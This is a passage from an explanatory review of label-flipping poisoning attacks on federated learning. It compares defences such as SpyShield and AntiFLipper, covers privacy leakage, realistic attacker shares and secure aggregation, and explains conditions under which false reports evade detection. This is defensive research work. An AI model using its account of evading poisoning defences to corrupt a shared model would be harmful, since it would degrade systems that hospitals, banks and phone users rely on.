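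*GShield* tests only single-pair flips. With five safe rounds and 25% attackers, its source-class recall on Fashion-MNIST was 92.3%, compared with 85.0% for FLAME and 80.5% for Krum. On EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten digits, its recall was 97.9%, compared with 87.3% for FLAME. With 15 safe rounds, recall fell to 88.4% on EMNIST but rose from 83.7% to 91.2% on one of the network-traffic data sets. More safe rounds should give a better picture of honest behaviour, but a baseline from early training may not suit later rounds, when honest updates look different.

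Full multi-target flips change more of the output layer than single-pair flips, so GShield might detect them more easily. The safe phase is a more serious problem, because a server that can't identify malicious clients later in training usually can't guarantee that the first rounds are free of them. Attackers present from the start could become part of the baseline.

### Clients that test each other's models

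SpyShield has clients test one another's models on the labelled data they already hold. To hide individual models from the testers, the server blends each one with those of two or three other clients. In experiments by Elgharieb and colleagues, the model under test makes up 75% of the blend. Several clients test different blends of the same model and report the accuracy or loss.

A malicious tester with flipped labels will find that good models perform badly. The server therefore averages the results from each tester and ignores testers whose average is below the median. It then averages the remaining results for each tested client and excludes clients whose average is below the median from that round.

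This rule excludes about half of the clients, regardless of how many are malicious. With three attackers among 30 clients, it excludes about 15 clients, including at least 12 of the 27 honest ones. With 40 attackers among 100 clients, it excludes about 50, including at least ten of the 60 honest ones. Excluded clients can contribute again in later rounds, but under label skew a single round may lose most examples of a rare class.

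Elgharieb and colleagues tested SpyShield on Fashion-MNIST with $\alpha=0.5$. The attackers swapped labels in five pairs and also used the false labels when testing other clients' models. The table gives the highest accuracy reached in 250 rounds, with the range over four SpyShield configurations.

| Malicious clients | No attack | FedAvg | Median | SpyShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 87.4% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 86.8–87.5% |
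| 10 of 50 | 87.7% | 82.9% | 86.2% | 86.6–87.0% |
| 40 of 100 | 87.1% | 82.9% | 84.2% | 86.9–87.5% |

SpyShield's accuracy stays close to the level without an attack, even when 40% of clients are attackers. But the reported accuracy is the best of 250 rounds, which makes the results look better than they would in practice, where an operator couldn't pick that round without test data. This may also explain why FedAvg looks so much better here than in the benchmark by Rahman and colleagues, where its accuracy fell to about 50% on MNIST, an easier dataset. Elgharieb and colleagues report no detection rates.

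Testing also requires clients to download a lot of data. With 100 clients and blends of four, each client receives about 33 models per round. If the model is a 45-megabyte ResNet-18, each client would download almost 1.5 gigabytes per round. Elgharieb and colleagues suggest using fewer tests in large systems.

### One round of AntiFLipper

In AntiFLipper, the defence by Rahman and colleagues, each client tests only the shared model, on its own data. The obvious approach would be to distrust clients that report low accuracy, but an honest client may simply hold more examples of difficult classes. AntiFLipper corrects for this. A round works as follows:

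1. Before training, client $j$ runs the shared model on its data. For each label $k$, it reports its number of examples $n_{jk}$ and the number $c_{jk}$ that the model classifies correctly, along with its overall accuracy $a_j$. For ten classes, the report takes 84 bytes.
2. The server combines the reports, weighted by each client's trust $\tau_i$, to estimate the model's accuracy on each class.
3. It works out the accuracy to expect from each client's label mix and subtracts this from the reported accuracy. The difference is the *residual*.
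4. It checks the direction of each client's output-layer update against the coordinate-wise median of all of them. If a client's cosine similarity is unusually low (more than three robust standard deviations below the median similarity), the client fails the check and gets the lowest residual of the round.
5. It raises the trust of clients with above-average residuals and lowers the trust of the others. The change is proportional to the square of the gap.
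6. After two warm-up rounds, it flags any client that fails the direction check or has less than 5% of an equal share of trust. It permanently excludes clients with six flags, but never more than 40% of all clients.
7. It averages the models of the remaining clients, weighted by trust.

The estimate for class $k$ in step 2 is

$$\hat A_k = \frac{\sum_i \tau_i c_{ik}}{\sum_i \tau_i n_{ik}} .$$

If client $j$ holds $N_j$ examples in total, its residual in step 3 is

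$$r_j = a_j - \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_k n_{jk}\,\hat A_k .$$

Suppose a client holds examples of only two of the model's classes, with 20% of its data in the first and 80% in the second. The shared model has an accuracy of 0.9 on the first class and 0.5 on the second. It mistakes the first for the second at a rate of 0.05, and the second for the first at a rate of 0.2. In its other errors, it chooses one of the remaining classes. If the client is honest, it reports

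$$0.2\times0.9 + 0.8\times0.5 = 0.58 .$$

That figure is low for this model, but it equals the value the server predicts from the label mix, so the residual is zero.

If the client swaps all its labels, the model agrees with a label only when it makes the matching mistake. The client reports

$$0.2\times0.05 + 0.8\times0.2 = 0.17 .$$

Its label counts now show 80% of its data in the first class, so the server expects

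$$0.8\times0.9 + 0.2\times0.5 = 0.82 ,$$

and the residual is −0.65. If the client swaps a random quarter of its labels instead, the residual is a quarter as large, about −0.16.

Suppose eight attackers keep a residual of −0.65 and twelve honest clients keep a residual of zero. With the benchmark's settings, each attacker's trust falls from 5% to zero in the fourth round. In practice this takes longer, because the shared model is poor at first and the attackers' reports distort the class estimates.

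A single-pair flip is harder to find this way than a map that flips every class, because it produces a much smaller residual. In the earlier example, where the model recognises 70% of cats and calls 20% of dogs cats, a client that relabels its dogs as cats scores 50 points lower than expected on those examples. They make up only a tenth of its data, so the residual is about −0.05. This method doesn't require attackers to resemble each other, so it should work better than clustering when they use different flip maps. Rahman and colleagues tested neither single-pair flips nor attackers with different maps, since all their attackers share the same five swaps.

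### How many attackers does AntiFLipper find?

AntiFLipper found every attacker and excluded no honest client when 40% of clients made full flips, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with both IID and moderately skewed data. No other method in the benchmark did this in all four settings. On moderately skewed CIFAR-10, accuracy was 72.0 ± 0.6%, and the server had excluded all eight attackers by round 15 on average.

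The absence of false positives is weaker evidence of accuracy because the server may exclude at most 40% of clients, which is exactly the attackers' share in these tests. Once it has excluded every attacker, it can't exclude anyone else. In tests with attacker shares of 10% to 30%, where the limit left room for false positives, AntiFLipper still found every attacker, but in some settings it wrongly excluded one or two honest clients, up to 14% on average.

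It also found every attacker when they flipped only half of their labels (by round 24) or a quarter (by round 39). Excluding them didn't improve the model, because it also removed their correctly labelled examples. Accuracy was 71.3% and 72.1%, compared with 71.9% and 73.6% for undefended training. When a random half of the clients took part in each round, the defence again found every attacker, but not until round 34.

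The reports and the direction check fail in different settings. The table shows how each performs alone on CIFAR-10. The first four numeric columns give detection rates when 40% of clients are attackers, and the last gives the share of honest clients excluded when there are no attackers.

| Evidence | Honest reports, $\alpha=1$ | False reports, $\alpha=1$ | Honest reports, $\alpha=0.1$ | False reports, $\alpha=0.1$ | Honest clients excluded, $\alpha=0.1$ |
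|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted accuracy | 100% | 67% | 88% | – | 92% |
| Residual | 100% | 62% | 96% | 0% | 2% |
| Direction check | 100% | 100% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Residual and direction check | 100% | 100% | 96% | 4% | 0% |

Under moderate skew, the direction check alone matches the full method's accuracy of 72.2%, without client reports. The reports become essential under strong skew, where honest updates point in such different directions that the check finds only one of the 24 attackers. With honest reports, AntiFLipper found 23 of the 24 and reached 49.1% accuracy, compared with 43.8% without a defence. The standard deviation was about 12 points, but AntiFLipper was ahead in all three runs.

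### The cost of excluding honest clients

Under strong skew, relying on unadjusted accuracy reports greatly lowers the model's accuracy. In runs without attackers, the server excluded an average of 18.3 of 20 honest clients, and accuracy fell to 16.3%, compared with 57.6% for undefended training. Even at $\alpha=0.5$, a common setting in experiments, the server excluded 16 of the 20, and accuracy was 40.7%, compared with 66.5% for AntiFLipper.

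The exclusions built up over many rounds. Clients with difficult classes report lower accuracy and lose trust, so the shared model has less chance to learn those classes. Its accuracy on them then probably falls further, which brings other clients that hold them under suspicion.

A cap on exclusions doesn't prevent this. With the 40% limit, the server excluded only eight honest clients, but accuracy was still just 16.8%. The low trust of the remaining clients may have been as harmful as the exclusions, since the server weights each model by trust.

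In the same runs without attackers, AntiFLipper excluded no clients, but its accuracy was 54.3%, about three points below undefended training. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to the trust weights. This explanation is uncertain because the version with the residual but no direction check also uses trust weights and reached 60.2%. All these averages come from three runs with standard deviations of 7 to 11 points.

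### Why do false reports succeed under strong skew?

An attacker can train on flipped labels but test the shared model on the original ones and report that result. Rahman and colleagues prove that if the flipped labels had no effect on the model, this report would be statistically the same as an honest client's, and no defence based only on reports could identify attackers better than chance.

After the first round, the model has trained on the attacker's pictures with false labels, so it does slightly worse on them than on other clients' pictures of the same class. This is why unadjusted reports and the residual each reveal more than 60% of lying attackers under moderate skew, and the direction check reveals the rest.

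Under strong skew, AntiFLipper found one of 24 attackers, and its accuracy of 43.1% was no better than undefended training. The correction for label mix is partly responsible. Suppose the model recognises 60% of honest clients' deer but only 40% of the attackers' deer, because it was trained on those labelled as dogs. If the attackers hold 40% of all deer images and every client has equal trust per image, the server estimates the model's accuracy on deer as 52%, which is 12 points above the attackers' figure. If strong skew leaves the attackers with 90% of the deer, the estimate falls to 42%, only two points above their figure.

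The server cannot tell from these counts whether deer are naturally hard to classify or the attackers have made them so. If an honest client held most of the examples of a hard class, the correction would rightly discount its low accuracy, and it discounts the attackers' low accuracy for the same reason.

Measurements by Rahman and colleagues agree with this account and show that the correction removed most of the evidence. They calculated how often a randomly chosen attacker scores below a randomly chosen honest client, where 50% is chance. For false reports under strong skew, the figure was 64–73% with unadjusted accuracy and 46–58% with the residual.

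Two suggested changes are to leave a client's own report out of the estimate used to judge it and to make the estimate for each class more robust. Leaving out one report would help if a single attacker held most of the deer images. If three attackers shared them, the other two attackers' reports would still lower the estimate.

### What do the reports reveal about private data?

A client's class counts reveal its full label distribution. If the classes were diagnoses, a hospital's report would show how many patients had each one. On a phone, the counts could show what the owner photographs or buys. *Whispers of Data* (2025) treats inferring these distributions as a serious attack in its own right, because they expose a participant's preferences.

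Ordinary updates already leak some of this information. *Fed-Listing* (2026) describes how a curious server with similar data can infer a client's label distribution from the client's output-layer gradients. Perifanis and Pavlidis recovered all the labels in a batch of five private sketches from one client's single-step update, although this required careful tuning. The reports give the server exact numbers instead of estimates, without any attack.

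Secure aggregation offers more protection. When Perifanis and Pavlidis had only the average update of five or ten clients, they recovered 75% of the label counts, less than the 80% they would have got by guessing that all classes were equally common. Rahman and colleagues propose using secure aggregation for the reports too, but haven't built this version. The server would learn only the totals for each class and send the estimated accuracies to the clients. Each client would then calculate its own residual and return only that number. This would hide each client's counts, but the direction check would still need each client's output-layer update, which also leaks information about the labels.

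## How likely is such an attack to work outside the laboratory?

The attack's chance of success depends mainly on the share of clients the attacker can control. In a system of millions of phones, that share is probably tiny, and label flipping then has little effect on overall accuracy. If the clients are a few hospitals or banks, a single malicious one can make up 10–40% of the total, the share that defence papers commonly assume. The evidence for both cases comes almost entirely from simulations.

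### How many phones would an attacker need?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that research on poisoning has assumed far too many malicious clients. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which uses federated learning for its phone keyboard, Gboard. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million Android devices to control 25% of the clients. Phones cost about $25 each, and someone who hijacks other people's phones instead has to evade malware scanners for as long as training lasts. Anyone who managed this could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's developer could control a large share of clients more easily, but could probably also take over the server, which defence papers assume is honest.

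Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore estimate that an attacker could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning, and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device's software. Earlier studies of indiscriminate attacks assumed 20–50%. The table converts such shares into numbers of clients.

| System | One attacker | 0.1% | 10% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
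| 10 hospitals | 10% | – | 1 | 4 |
| 1,000 devices | 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 400 |
| 1 billion phones | 0.0000001% | 1 million | 100 million | 400 million |

The 0.1% limit comes from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, and nobody has counted compromised clients in a real system. It also depends on the provider being able to keep out large numbers of fake clients.

### What did 0.1% of clients achieve?

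The main label flip in these experiments is a multi-target flip that reverses the order of the labels, so every class is swapped with another. This makes five swaps on CIFAR-10, 31 on FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes) and 50 on a set of shopping records. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested a second relabelling rule, and they generally report results for whichever did more damage. The table gives their main results for plain averaging when 0.1% of participants are attackers.

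| Data set | Clients | Attackers | Clients per round | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 1 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Shopping records | 5,000 | 5 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 34 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% |

These losses are small even though each attacker had 500 to 1,000 times as much data as the average client, which makes its training longer and its update larger. *Norm bounding*, a simple defence in which the server shortens any update above a set length before averaging, reduced the losses further. With this defence, 0.1% attackers lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point on any of the three data sets, and even 1% attackers lowered it by less than a point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues also recommend capping the number of examples each client can use.

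Attackers this rare are absent from most rounds. On FEMNIST, about 95% of rounds would include no attacker, and the single CIFAR-10 attacker would take part in about 25 of 1,000 rounds. In the rounds without an attacker, honest clients can repair the damage.

The paper's exact loss figures warrant caution. For FEMNIST, the introduction gives a loss of two points, but a later section gives about five. The measure can also understate the damage, because it compares the highest accuracy reached in any round with and without the attack. A model could reach its best accuracy during rounds without attackers and be worse when training ends.

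The bigger limitation for multi-target flips is that the experiments cover only indiscriminate attacks and measure only overall accuracy. If FEMNIST's classes were equally common, an attack that reduced recall to zero on three of them would lower overall accuracy by only about four points. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. Their results therefore don't show that flipping two or three pairs of labels would be harmless to the people who depend on those classes.

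### Can a few well-chosen labels do more?

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found much greater harm from a similarly small share of false labels. On image problems with two classes, changing 0.1% of the labels at each step lowered accuracy by around 6%, and changing up to 25% lowered it to the level of random guessing. With ten classes, changing 5% of the labels lowered accuracy by 10–19%. In their introduction, they describe severe harm from changing 1% of labels, but they don't report experimental results for that setting separately.

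The attacker in the experiments can read the model's parameters and all the other participants' data, and it can choose again in every epoch which labels to change. An ordinary attacker who relabels the photos on a phone once, before training starts, can do none of this. The server uses plain averaging, and the model is logistic regression, which applies an output layer directly to the pixels. Its loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the effect of each false label is easier to calculate than in a deep network.

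A fixed flip map seems much weaker. When Rahman and colleagues had 10% of clients swap all their labels, accuracy on moderately skewed CIFAR-10 was still 74.3% without a defence. They don't report accuracy without attackers at that level of skew, but their defence reached 74.1% after excluding every attacker, so the loss was probably very small. The attacker's knowledge can't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because their models are so different. Still, a low share of false labels is reassuring only if the attacker can't see the model and adapt to it.

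### Does it matter when the attackers take part?

The model a server releases depends heavily on the last few training rounds. In the single-pair experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, models usually recovered from early poisoning, although a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50–100 rounds to do so. When poisoning started at round 75 of 200, one CIFAR-10 model ended with source-class recall about ten points below normal.

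If at least one attacker took part in the last round, recall for the source class was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if none did. When the five clients in a round included three or four more attackers than in the round before, recall could drop by 40 to 60 points, and it rose by similar amounts when the attackers left. A server with a clean test set could therefore save the model after each round and release one from before a sudden drop in any class's recall.

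Random sampling doesn't help by itself when attackers are common. With 40% of clients attacking and making five swaps, Rahman and colleagues measured 46.1% accuracy without a defense when a random half of the 20 clients took part in each round, compared with 44.2% when all did. The expected share of attackers is the same in both cases, but it varies more with sampling, and attackers would outnumber honest clients in about 8% of sampled rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to data poisoning. Sampling protects a large fleet because attackers are rare there.

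The sampling may not be random either. Tolpegin and colleagues point out that Gboard trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so many honest phones are unavailable during the day. If only a tenth of honest phones but all compromised ones were available at some hour, compromised phones making up 0.1% of the fleet would be about 1% of those available. That share is still low, but greater attacker availability can cause serious damage in a small system. In tests with 50 clients, when attackers filled most places in each round after round 75, recall fell by more than 20 points if at least 10% of all clients were malicious. Below 10%, greater availability made little difference. Limiting how often each client can take part would reduce this risk.

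### One bad member in a small group

Groups of institutions, by contrast, have between two and about a hundred clients, all of which normally take part in every round. One dishonest member of a group of ten is 10% of the clients, and a hospital with half of the patients has half of the weight in FedAvg.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks by institutions unlikely because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and a member that sabotaged the model would risk criminal liability. In their experiment on this setting, data poisoning had no effect, even under plain averaging. But they used about 50 institutions and assumed that a small percentage of the institutions' customers or patients had supplied false data. They didn't test a small group in which one member's labels are all wrong.

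An honest member's labels can also be wrong. An employee or outside supplier could tamper with the member's labelling system, or a faulty conversion table could exchange two diagnosis codes in every record. The faulty table would cause an accidental mutual swap, which the contract would not prevent.

In the benchmark by Rahman and colleagues, the undefended model's accuracy was about 13 points lower with 30% attackers than with 10%. One such member might therefore reduce overall accuracy only a little in a group of ten equal members, but could reduce it a lot in a group of three. This is a rough guide, because the benchmark divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients rather than using a hospital network, and accuracy on individual classes can fall even when overall accuracy holds up.

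### Evidence from network intrusion detection

Intrusion detection is a plausible use of federated learning for groups of organisations, which can train a shared model to recognise malicious network traffic without showing each other their own traffic. Most intrusion-detection experiments have only two classes, malicious and harmless, so they can't test an attack that flips labels in several separate pairs of classes.

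In *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2025), Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues had one of ten clients flip between 1% and 25% of its labels. The results follow no clear pattern. On one data set, accuracy was 96.8% without an attack. It was 4.3% when the client flipped 1% of its labels, 96.8% with 3%, 3.2% with 10% and 92.0% with 25%. They conclude that label flipping fails as an attack because such large drops are easy to spot.

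More likely, the models had hardly learned anything. The clients' average loss without an attack was 0.64, and a model that gives both classes a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Predictions that close to even can reverse after a tiny change in training. The figures of 96.8% and 3.2% also add up to 100%, as they would if the model gave all traffic the same label and switched from one label to the other. One per cent of one client's labels is 0.1% of the total, so the flips themselves are unlikely to have reversed nearly every prediction. These results are therefore poor evidence that label flipping is dangerous or that it is easy to detect.

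Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, tested three clients, one of them malicious. Each client trained 100 decision trees, and the server classified traffic by a majority vote of all 300. The attacker flipped up to 60% of its labels, but the combined model's accuracy stayed within 0.02 percentage points of 99.96% because the honest clients' 200 trees outvoted the attacker's 100.

This protection comes from the voting, so it doesn't apply to FedAvg, where false labels change the parameters that everyone shares. Even with voting, if all 100 of the attacker's trees were wrong about some type of traffic, the vote would fail once 51 of the 200 honest trees were wrong too. Honest members may well make such mistakes on an attack they have rarely seen. The experiment was also a single run on an easy task.

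The attacker's own model was much worse than the combined one. Its accuracy fell to 97.7% with 40% of the attacker's labels flipped and to 84.3% with 60% flipped, so a server with its own labelled traffic could have noticed the drop. With 20% flipped, its accuracy was 99.8%, which would be hard to tell from that of an honest member's model.

Two broader studies found that the harm from label flipping varies. In *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2024) concluded that it can significantly harm intrusion detection, especially when it targets particular classes. Their 2025 paper, *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, reported effects ranging from severe to highly mitigated, depending on the training settings and the data. They also found the attacks difficult to counter when clients'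 data differ, which fits the results for image classifiers under label skew.

### When the server can't see individual updates

Secure aggregation makes defence harder in either kind of system. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have the updates 2, 3 and 10. The first and second share the number 7, the first and third share −4, and the second and third share 5. In each pair, the earlier client adds the number and the later one subtracts it:

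$$2+7-4=5,\qquad 3-7+5=1,\qquad 10+4-5=9 .$$

The server receives 5, 1 and 9, which add up to 15, the same total as the original updates. It can calculate the average but can't tell that the third client's update was much larger than the others. Real systems use very large random numbers, so the masked updates reveal nothing about the originals.

Besides Krum, this rules out LFighter, FLTrust and AntiFLipper's direction check in their usual forms. A server could collect separate sums from small groups of clients and compare them. If 0.1% of clients were attackers, about 90% of 100-client groups would contain none. But averaging over 100 clients would shrink an attacker's effect on the group's result to a hundredth of its size. Smaller groups would dilute it less but give honest clients less privacy.

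Some protections can move to the client. A label flipper runs the ordinary training code, so that code can cap the number of examples and shorten large updates before masking them. This wouldn't stop an attacker who had also altered the software. The server can still monitor each class's recall on clean examples, although a drop wouldn't identify who caused it.

### Has it ever happened?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a label-flipping attack on a deployed federated system, whether the attack targeted one pair of classes or several. *Federated Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2024) comes closer to real conditions than most studies because its intrusion-detection system ran on Raspberry Pi and Nvidia Jetson computers, but the researchers carried out the poisoning themselves.

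Tolpegin and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Malicious users quickly taught it to produce racist and offensive language. Tay wasn't a federated system, and nobody flipped class labels, but the incident shows that people will feed bad data to a learning system when they can do so through ordinary use, without buying or hijacking devices.

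The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. False labels never leave the client, and an operator may not notice a small loss of accuracy. As Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, a provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%.
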